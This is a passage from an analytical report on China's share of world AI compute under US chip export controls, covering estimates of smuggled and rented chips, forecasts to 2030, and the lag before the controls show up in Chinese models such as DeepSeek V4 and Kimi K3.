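A ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's is not yet a flow share, since it leaves out other manufacturers on both sides. The world is adding about 30 million H100e in 2026, so Nvidia's 23 million is roughly 77 per cent of the total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80 per cent of China's AI compute, which puts Chinese output at 1.1 million H100e. China's flow share from its own production is therefore

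1.1 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.7%

If Nvidia makes 100 million H100e in 2028 and still accounts for 77 per cent of the world total, the world adds 130 million H100e that year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei gets about 68 per cent of Chinese HBM. If other Chinese designers produce as much computing power per unit of HBM as Huawei does, China makes 1.5 million H100e, or 1.2 per cent of world additions.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is rough and deliberately optimistic. It assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e. If Huawei still accounts for 68 per cent of Chinese production, the middle of that range implies a total of about 22 million H100e for China.

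The table interpolates the values for 2027 and 2029 and holds world additions at 130 million after 2028. It excludes all imported and rented chips from the start of 2026 and ignores retirements.

| Year | World additions (million H100e) | China's additions (million H100e) | Flow share | Stock share at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | – | 9.0% |
| 2026 | 30 | 1.1 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
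| 2027 | 62 | 0.7 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 2028 | 130 | 1.5 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 2029 | 130 | 5.7 | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 130 | 22 | 17% | 6.5% |

On this path, China's share of the world's compute reaches its low point of about 2 per cent around the end of 2028, when its share of newly added compute overtakes its share of the existing stock. If world additions kept doubling each year, the low point would come in mid-2029. If Chinese HBM production also grew only tenfold by 2030 instead of 18-fold, it would come around the end of 2029. If Chinese output stayed near 1 per cent of Nvidia's, China's share would not start to rise this decade.

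The starting share hardly affects the date. Some estimates put China's share at about 5 per cent of the world's H100e, and starting from that figure gives 1.8 per cent at the end of 2028 instead of 2.1. The difference is small because most of the world's chips will be less than two years old by then.

Two outside forecasts support parts of the table. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world would have 100 million H100e in December 2027, close to the table's 112 million. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's AI compute will grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028. The world's stock in the table grows 12-fold over the same three years, so a Chinese share of 9 per cent would fall to 2 per cent.

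### Forecasts of faster Chinese growth

Newer, unpublished work by the AI Futures Project assumes a very different path, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI. In that work, China's share of world compute rises from 11 per cent in 2026 to nearly 16 per cent by the end of the decade, so its low point would have come in 2026 or earlier.

That path requires a high flow share. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, and the AI Futures Project expects 300 by 2030. If China goes from 11 per cent of the first figure to 16 per cent of the second, it adds about 45 of the 270 new gigawatts:

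(0.16 × 300 − 0.11 × 30) ÷ (300 − 30) ≈ 17%

In the table, China's flow share is 1 to 4 per cent until 2028. Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's share is larger in gigawatts than in compute. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts and about 5 per cent in H100e, which implies that a gigawatt in China provides about 40 per cent as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere.

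If that figure stayed at 40 per cent, China's 16 per cent of the world's gigawatts would give it about 7 per cent of the world's H100e, still a larger share than in 2026. If it fell below about 28 per cent, China's share of H100e would be smaller in 2030 than in 2026, even if its share of gigawatts grew as forecast. This could easily happen, since Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, while Huawei's manufacturing process is barely improving.

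Supply accounts for the rest of the difference. The AI Futures Project's path covers chips from any source, including imports. If all 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong entered service in 2026, and smugglers brought in as much as they did in 2025 (an estimated 480,000 H100e), China's flow share for the year would be about 7 per cent instead of 3.7. But to get 17 per cent of new capacity for several years, China would need either much more HBM or much larger imports than it has now.

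Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an industry analysis, is more optimistic about domestic production. It estimates 13.9-fold growth in Huawei's chip supply over nine quarters and 20.6-fold growth in CXMT's over eleven, or about 3.2-fold and 3-fold a year. If China's total output grew 3.2-fold a year from its 2026 level, its flow share would be 5.7 per cent in 2027 and 8.7 per cent in 2028. Its stock share would reach a low of about 5.7 per cent in mid-2027.

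Epoch AI's assumptions about Chinese memory imply almost the same growth rate as Futurum's, so the two dates differ mainly because the starting points differ. Production that starts at 1.1 million H100e and grows 3.2-fold a year reaches 11 million in 2028. But most of that 1.1 million depends on foreign HBM or on slower, cheaper memory, and production based on Chinese HBM starts from a base several times smaller. Futurum itself says HBM limits Huawei's output, which makes the 2027 date hard to defend without large supplies of foreign HBM.

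Of the published work, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) comes closest to forecasting the date of the lowest share. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies, the American total peaks at 7 times the Chinese total in 2027 and falls to 3 or 5 times by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production.

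With strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200s, Rhodium Group expects a 12-fold lead in 2027. It expects the lead to be 17-fold by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, or 5-fold if it grows quickly. Strict controls therefore reduce China's lowest share and make its date depend more on Chinese chip production. The fast-growth case is much more favourable to China than the table above, in which the rest of the world has about 14 times China's compute at the end of 2030, even with Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for that year.

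In a still higher forecast, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering expects China's share of global computing capacity to rise from 21 to 30 per cent by 2030, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. His figures cover computing in general, so they can't be used to date the low point for AI chips.

### Why self-sufficiency can rise while the share falls

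Investment banks often forecast China's self-sufficiency in AI chips, meaning the fraction of its demand that domestic suppliers meet. This fraction can rise quickly just because imports stop.

Suppose Chinese companies buy 2 million H100e in a year when the world adds 30 million, and half of what they buy is Chinese-made. Self-sufficiency is 50 per cent and the flow share is 6.7 per cent. The next year, imports end, Chinese factories raise their output to 1.2 million and the world adds 62 million. Self-sufficiency rises to 100 per cent, but the flow share falls to 1.9 per cent.

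*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia held about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that its chief executive put the figure at 50 per cent in May 2025. Chinese suppliers gained much of the difference, but they can hold more of a restricted market even while China's share of the world's chips falls.

The result also depends on how "demand" is defined. McGuire expects Chinese companies' need for compute to grow faster than domestic output, so self-sufficiency might fall as well if demand means what those companies would buy given the chance.

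### What could move the date

If HBM yields were twice as high as Epoch AI assumes from 2027 onwards, and Chinese chip output doubled as a result, China's share of the stock of AI chips would reach its lowest point only three to six months earlier. The change is small because China's share of the stock would also be higher, at about 3 per cent instead of 2, so its share of new chips would have to climb further to catch up.

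Foreign memory could have a larger effect. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100e, only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output, but Epoch AI considers that much memory implausible because it would cost over $40 billion. China could stop its share falling without matching Nvidia's output. Its share of the stock in the table is 3.2 per cent at the start of 2028, so it would need about 4.1 million H100e that year instead of 1.5 million. The extra memory would cost a little over $10 billion at Epoch AI's price. This is dozens of times as much memory as Epoch AI thinks Huawei is getting from smugglers in 2026, but it could become legally available if the US relaxed its rules. SMIC would also have to make enough processors to use it.

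Slower growth outside China would mainly raise China's lowest share. If the world kept adding 30 million H100e a year after 2026, China's share would bottom out in mid-2028 at about 4.5 per cent. That moves the date by only half a year but more than doubles the lowest share. A slowdown that began after 2028 would come too late to change the lowest share much. Europe 2031 projects that the world's stock, measured in gigawatts, will be growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031 because of a shortage of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. The table's constant additions after 2028 imply about the same growth rate.

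A disruption in Taiwan could end the fall in China's share almost at once, since most American-designed AI chips are made there. If it stopped 90 per cent of the rest of the world's additions in 2027 while Chinese factories continued as before, the world would add about 6.8 million H100e, including 0.7 million made in China. China's share of additions would rise to 10 per cent, above its 5.8 per cent share of the stock.

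The stock share would rise only to about 6.3 per cent by the end of that year, because the world would be adding so few chips. The United States would keep the large stock it had already built, so its lead would shrink slowly.

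## Measurements of China's share of world compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 per cent. They count different chips in different units, so a lower estimate in a later year does not show that the share has fallen.

| Estimate | Date | Unit | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | H100e | Chips bought through official channels, including Huawei's | Just over 5% |
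| Europe 2031, from the same data | Start of 2026 | Gigawatts | The same chips | About 11% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | H100e | All chips in China, plus those rented abroad | 14% |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Computing power | China's total | About 15% |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so a rented chip counts toward the cloud company's total. Its Chinese category consists of Huawei's own chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips sold to mainland customers. It leaves out smuggled chips.

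The imports data show which country chips end up in, not who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This method relies on customs records, and 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, that it works because Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. China's share is about 18 per cent when measured by number of chips, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

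ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute. One added up every known source of chips, and the other, by Nick Corvino, inferred the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

### From 5 to 15 per cent

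Adding the missing chips to Epoch AI's ownership figure removes most of the disagreement. The table starts from the official purchases and uses a world total of about 20 million H100e.

| Chips | H100e | Running share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.12 million | 5.6% |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 0.20 million | 6.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 9.8% |
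| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 15% |

About 0.7 million of the H100e in the first row are Huawei's, and nearly all the rest are Nvidia's. The second row is ChinaTalk's count for nine companies, of which Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest. Epoch AI's world total doesn't include these chips, so counting them adds to both the numerator and the denominator of China's share.

The world total already includes smuggled and rented chips, because Nvidia sold them. Adding them to China's share therefore requires subtracting them from the shares of other owners, which for rented chips are American and Asian cloud companies.

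The first three rows add up to almost 10 per cent, which agrees with the imports data. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the imports figure runs to mid-2026 and customs records probably include only part of the smuggling. All four rows add up to 3.0 million H100e. ChinaTalk's total is lower mainly because it uses a smaller estimate for smuggling.

Rented chips probably account for about 4 per cent of world compute. This share compares ChinaTalk's rental estimate from spring 2026 with the world total at that time, which was probably closer to 25 million H100e than 20 million.

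China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a Chinese government speech that a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, or 8 per cent of the world total. If they are 8-bit operations, both numbers are half as large. This is only a rough check, but the 16-bit figure falls between the table's totals for chips in China with and without smuggling.

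The AI Futures Project's estimate of 15 per cent is harder to explain. By the end of 2024, official purchases and Huawei's chips made up only about 7 per cent of the world's H100e, so the estimate must either include a lot of smuggled or rented compute or rest on different assumptions about the chips.

### Why China's share is larger in watts

Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, which is why Europe 2031's figure in gigawatts is more than twice its figure in H100e. If s is China's share of compute and its chips use w times as much power per unit of compute as chips elsewhere, then

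power share = (s × w) ÷ (s × w + 1 − s)

With s at 5 per cent and w at 2.5, the power share is 11.6 per cent.

The power ratings that Epoch AI lists for most chips show where the difference comes from. An H20 draws 400 watts and counts as 0.15 H100e, so it needs about 2,700 watts per H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910B needs about 1,150 watts per H100e and its 910C about 910, while an H100 needs 700 and a B200 about 475.

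US export rules caused part of this gap, because Nvidia met their thresholds by cutting the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth. Measuring China's share in gigawatts therefore overstates how much arithmetic its chips can do, and measuring it in H100 equivalents (H100e) understates how much inference they can run.

### The trend since 2022

Epoch AI says that China's share of owned compute has fallen over time, and its quarterly sales estimates for each type of chip show when. The table below adds up these estimates, counting all A800s, H800s, H20s and Huawei chips as Chinese. It also counts 15 per cent of the A100s that Nvidia sold up to September 2022, the midpoint of the 10 to 20 per cent range in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For now, it leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

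| End of | Share of chips added since the previous row | Share of all chips sold since 2022 (H100e) | The same share in watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| December 2023 | 4.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| June 2024 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| December 2024 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| March 2025 | 6.9% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| September 2025 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

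China's share of world compute rose during the first year of the controls. Chinese companies bought so many A800s and H800s that they acquired about 16 per cent of the world's new compute in the first nine months of 2023. The share began to fall only when the United States blocked sales of those chips in October 2023, which is consistent with Heim and Huang's account of the controls. It then halved within about 15 months.

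The fall in China's share paused in early 2025, when Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s and Huawei made more of its better chip. It resumed after the H20 ban in April. China's share of the stock closely followed its share of the flow, with little sign of a long delay between a rule that cut purchases and a lower share of the stock.

Measured in watts, China's share of world compute hardly fell between September 2023 and March 2025, because Chinese companies bought many inefficient chips in place of efficient ones. The control affected how much computation China got per unit of electricity more than how much electricity its AI chips used.

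The early rows are the least reliable. Epoch AI warns that its coverage is weaker before 2023, and its estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024. The share for September 2023 may be one or two percentage points too high because most of the missing chips were outside China. The data exaggerate the sharp drop in the following quarter because they omit Huawei's sales. Assuming that China bought 10 or 20 per cent of the early A100s changes the September 2023 share by less than a percentage point.

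### Comparing the fall with the share equation

From October 2023 to September 2025, Chinese companies took 5.3 per cent of the world's new compute, by the same count. Under the share equation, if the world's additions grew 2.5-fold a year, a country's share would fall from 15.4 per cent to 8.9 per cent after one year and 6.6 per cent after two. In the sales data, China's share fell slightly faster, to 8.3 and then 5.9 per cent, because the recorded world stock grew about 16-fold in those two years, compared with roughly sixfold in the equation.

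The close match is weak evidence for the delayed-effect claim, because the equation is an accounting identity and must give the right result if the purchase and growth figures are correct. The flow share could have turned out differently, and it fell by about two thirds after October 2023.

If Chinese companies had received no new chips, their share of world compute in September 2025 would have been about 1 per cent. Their actual share was nearly six times that, and 84 per cent of their compute had arrived after the October 2023 rule, mostly as H20s and Huawei chips.

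The controls also do not account for the whole decline in China's share. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies raised their share of the world's compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Over that period China's share fell by more than 40 per cent, from 9.9 to 5.6 per cent, while the combined share of all remaining owners fell by about 14 per cent, from 27 to 23 per cent. Most of those owners faced no comparable ban, so the difference between the two declines is a better guide to the controls' effect than China's decline alone. It is still a rough guide, because the remaining owners include companies whose chips were smuggled into China or rented to Chinese customers.

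### Smuggled and rented chips change the picture

Epoch AI's separate estimates for 2024 and 2025 allow a partial correction for smuggling. With smuggled chips included, China's share of world compute was about 9.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 8.9 per cent at the end of 2025. This is a fall of less than a tenth, compared with about a quarter when only official purchases are counted.

China's share of world compute may have fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen between 2024 and the end of 2025. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom, so the share at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent. The range for 2024 is about 8 to 13 per cent.

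China's official purchases made up about 15 per cent of the world's chips in September 2023. At the end of 2025, purchases, smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and rented compute together also came to roughly 15 per cent, or 14 per cent if rentals are divided by the larger world total for spring. If Chinese companies rented little compute abroad in 2023, the share of the world's compute that they could use has barely changed since then. Rentals make the largest difference to this comparison, but nobody has published a history of them.

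That comparison favours China somewhat, because the 2023 figure leaves out any chips that Chinese companies were already renting or smuggling. The true share may have been higher then and have fallen since. But the large fall in the ownership data does not show a fall in what Chinese companies can use, because by spring 2026 more than a third of that compute was outside China and counted under other owners.

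### How far other errors matter

These figures don't account for chips that have stopped working, so the measured decline is entirely due to dilution. Chip failures would have changed the result very little so far. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had stopped working, in China and everywhere else, China's share of official purchases at the end of 2025 would have been 5.2 per cent instead of 5.6.

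Errors in rated speed could matter more, because Huawei supplies more than 60 per cent of the compute in the official Chinese total and Epoch AI cautions that the company's specifications may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips delivered only half their rated performance, the official share would be about 4 per cent. The fall since 2023 would also be steeper, because Huawei's chips make up most of China's recent additions.

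Huawei's numbers are a weak basis for a quarterly trend because Epoch AI enters one set of sales figures for every quarter of 2024 and another for every quarter of 2025. The quarterly changes in China's share therefore reflect H20 sales and the rest of the world's purchases, while Huawei's growth appears as a single step in January 2025. Epoch AI also cautions against taking the ranges around the Huawei figures too literally.

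Delays between delivery and use could also affect the estimate, because Epoch AI counts most chips when the vendor delivers them. If none of the chips delivered outside China in the last quarter of 2025 were running by the end of the year, but all of China's were, China's official share of working compute would have been about 6.8 per cent.

Counting data centres one by one would avoid some of these problems, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

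### What would count against the claim

The delayed-effect claim concerns what Chinese companies can do with AI, so the relevant share of world compute includes smuggled and rented chips. A fall in China's share of official chip purchases is a poor test of the claim, because a ban on sales lowers that share almost by definition. If the share including smuggled and rented chips stayed level while the controls were in force, it would seriously weaken the claim, because China's compute would be growing as fast as the rest of the world's.

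Figures for the end of 2026 would be a good test of the claim. At the current rate of growth, the world will have about 50 million H100e by then, and Chinese companies would need about 7 million, two and a half times ChinaTalk's spring count, to keep a 14 per cent share. A total near 7 million would be strong evidence against the claim, whereas 4 million would mean that the share had fallen to 8 per cent in less than a year.

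Only a large change in China's share would show up clearly, because the estimates are so wide. ChinaTalk's range for spring 2026 is equivalent to 9 to 24 per cent of a total of 20 million. A new count would have to use the same method and the same assumptions about undetected smuggling and rentals. Otherwise, a change in the assumptions could look like a change in China's share. Better records of who rents chips abroad would improve the estimates most, and the licence applications due under the November 2026 rule may give the American government its first systematic view of these rentals.

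## The delay between a chip control and its effect on AI models

A fall in a country's share of world compute affects the models its developers build next, not its existing ones. A model released today mostly depends on the chips its developer was using months ago. Any effect of the controls on Chinese models should therefore come later than the fall in China's share of compute.

### From a blocked shipment to a weaker model

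A vendor has to ship a new chip and a data centre has to install it before a developer can use it for experiments and training. The developer then has to test the model before releasing it. Because installation takes time, many of the roughly 530,000 H20s that China received in early 2025 were probably still entering service after the April control, so Chinese companies' working compute would have kept growing for some months.

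In 2025, Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, allowed 6 to 12 months for procuring and installing chips and 6 to 18 months for developing a model with them. The total is 12 to 30 months, which he summarised as one to two years. Running finished models involves no development stage, so a control can affect AI services sooner.

A sudden ban probably takes effect towards the faster end of this range. It also blocks orders the vendor has not yet shipped, as happened to more than $11 billion worth of H20s, so the months buyers normally wait for delivery do not delay its effect.

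Controls on chipmaking equipment take much longer to affect AI models. Grunewald expected equipment controls imposed in 2025 to start reducing chip output in the late 2020s and to affect models one to two years after that, or around 2030. He cited as a precedent the 2019 ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. He thought that ban was visibly limiting SMIC by 2023. He expected the delay for HBM controls to fall between those for chips and equipment. Huawei's stock of foreign HBM was due to run out during 2026, so the shortage might affect models in 2027 or 2028.

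The table adds a delay of one to two years to the earlier illustration, in which a country's share of compute roughly halves in the first year and is lowest after 2.2 years.

| | October 2023 control | April 2025 control |
|---|---|---|
| First effect on models | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Spring 2026 to spring 2027 |
| Share of compute has halved | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
| Models reflect the halved share | Late 2025 to late 2026 | Spring 2027 to spring 2028 |
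| Share of compute is lowest | End of 2025 | Mid-2027 |
| Models reflect the lowest share | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |

On this timetable, the 2023 control should have its largest effect in 2027 and the 2025 control in 2028 or 2029. The illustration assumes a clean cutoff, but Chinese companies kept obtaining smuggled, rented and Chinese-made compute after both controls. If China had to rely entirely on its own factories from 2026, its share would be lowest around the end of 2028, and its models would be furthest behind in about 2030.

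### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 15 months after the October 2023 control. By Grunewald's estimates, a model released then could easily have depended on chips bought before that control, and the available information about DeepSeek's hardware suggests that R1 did.

According to Heim and Huang, DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s. RAND says DeepSeek acquired these chips before the restrictions. It later added H800s, which were legal until October 2023. Heim and Huang cite a report that it had 50,000 H800s. That would be more than two fifths of all the H800s China bought, so the figure is probably too high or includes other Nvidia chips. DeepSeek could also rent chips in China and abroad.

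DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on only about 2,000 H800s. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would have lasted about 50 days. At the same efficiency, DeepSeek's 10,000 older A100s, bought before there were any controls, could have done it in about a month.

R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If that total includes V3, the extra training took less than a fifth as much compute as V3 did. These figures and the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 leave out failed experiments and the compute used to generate training data. Heim and Huang think DeepSeek probably needed its larger clusters to discover, by trial and error, how to train a model with so few chips.

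DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the controls before V3 came out, saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He estimated that his company needed four times as much computing power for the same results, twice as much because its training was less efficient and twice as much again because it got less out of its data. Liang was describing how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips rather than how many it had, though Heim and Huang call this a fourfold compute disadvantage.

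### Two explanations of DeepSeek's success

Brookings thought chip scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient, and it expected that advantage to last after China could make its own leading chips. It also pointed out that Chinese companies could buy chips on the black market or rent them abroad.

RAND replied that efficiency improves everywhere, citing an estimate that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months over 12 years. Epoch AI's figures suggest that DeepSeek's V3 was in line with that trend. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6.2 times as many as V3. V3 came out 21 months later, and at the rate RAND cited, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen by the same factor in that time.

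The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, because V3 was better than GPT-4. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, an updated V3 from March 2025 scored 136.5 and the original GPT-4 scored 125.8. So DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend, but by much less than the public reaction suggested. RAND observed that if a lack of compute produced better research, small start-ups would be leading the field.

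None of these texts made a forecast for 2026. If Brookings was right that the controls might be speeding China up, Chinese models should have kept pace or closed the gap. The defenders' argument implies that the gap would widen. Heim and Huang expected a significant effect if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train. With a delay of one to two years, some of these effects should have been visible by 2026.

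### The measured lag

Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average 7 months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Estimates of the lag in 2026 differ but don't show it clearly widening. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it came out in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with non-public questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimate by about six months, nearly as much as the average lag.

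The gap narrowed in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

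After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators concluded that China had closed the AI gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI.

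Kimi K3's other results were much weaker. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved about 39 per cent of some very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models in cybersecurity. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

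Zvi adds that the months are "denser now" because American models are improving faster. Epoch AI's scores support this. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while four leading Chinese models released since July all scored about 145, nearly nine points lower. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of eight points. The lag may therefore have shortened from about seven months to four while the capability gap hardly changed.

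Even a short lag can mean a large difference in what models can do. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which implies that its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

This difference doesn't show up on some tests because both models do so well on them. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private programming test V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. This is the most optimistic figure for China, and the same problem may affect it.

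### What DeepSeek V4 ran on

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4, and accounts differ. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says it used Nvidia chips. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed American official said DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the controls. Reuters could not establish how the official knew this.

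*From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) cites several sources suggesting that the training used a mixture of H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. According to AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, Huawei claims only a small role, saying that DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version.

If the official is right, V4 is mainly evidence of weak enforcement, and we can learn little from it about how well a developer can manage with an old stockpile. If Kumar and Sahu's sources are right, H800s bought by October 2023 were still helping to train a leading Chinese model two and a half years later. That would be a reason to expect a longer delay than Grunewald's one to two years, because developers can use the same chips for several generations of models.

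Huawei's role in running V4 is clearer. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to the model, and on the day of its release Huawei said that its whole line of large Ascend systems could run it. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) notes that, according to DeepSeek's technical report, the company also used both Nvidia and Ascend hardware to test one of its methods for dividing work among chips. If Chinese companies can serve users on Ascends, they can keep more of their Nvidia chips for training, so a shortage of Nvidia chips would take longer to affect new models.

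### Signs of shortage in late 2026

Within days of the November 2026 rule on remote access, there were reports that Chinese developers expected delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said the company usually leaves six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

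Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same person said the new computing restrictions could delay the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5.

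The Moonshot estimate is some of the most direct evidence that compute limits a leading Chinese developer, although the sources are anonymous and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate the harm from American rules. It also suggests that losing rented chips affects a developer faster than losing new deliveries, because it can remove capacity in the middle of a project.

Forecasters in late November expected the gap to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a gap of up to nine months. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. A Chinese telecoms analyst told Tao that the gap could last for quite some time because large training clusters are so expensive.

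A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than the average since 2023. The 2023 control should have its greatest effect in 2027, but even a larger increase in the lag that year would be hard to attribute to the earlier chip controls, because the rental rule and the defences against distillation will be affecting Chinese models at the same time.

### Why the lag is a weak test

A rough calculation shows how little the lag should respond to a loss of compute. Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms, and that both countries have the same algorithms. If a country's compute falls by a factor of F relative to its rival's, then

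extra lag in months = 12 × ln(F) ÷ ln(G × A)

where G is the yearly growth factor of the rival's training compute and A is the yearly gain from better algorithms. With fivefold growth in compute and RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, G × A is about 14. Halving a country's relative compute would then add only about three months to its lag.

China's share of officially purchased chips fell by a factor of 2.75 between September 2023 and the end of 2025, which would add four to five months to the gap. If smuggled and rented chips kept China's total share nearly level, the controls would have added almost nothing. Both results fit easily within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI measured. The fact that the gap did not widen in 2026 therefore does not show that compute is unimportant.

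Individual models can also deviate far from this formula. Grok 3, which xAI released a month after R1, used almost 90 times as much training compute as R1 by Epoch AI's estimates, yet it scored slightly lower on the index. This is probably partly because R1 reasons at length before answering.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can hide a chip shortage because the American developer has already paid for much of the computation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because a single expensive query could be reused many times.

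Nobody has established how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Both sides have a stake in the answer. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

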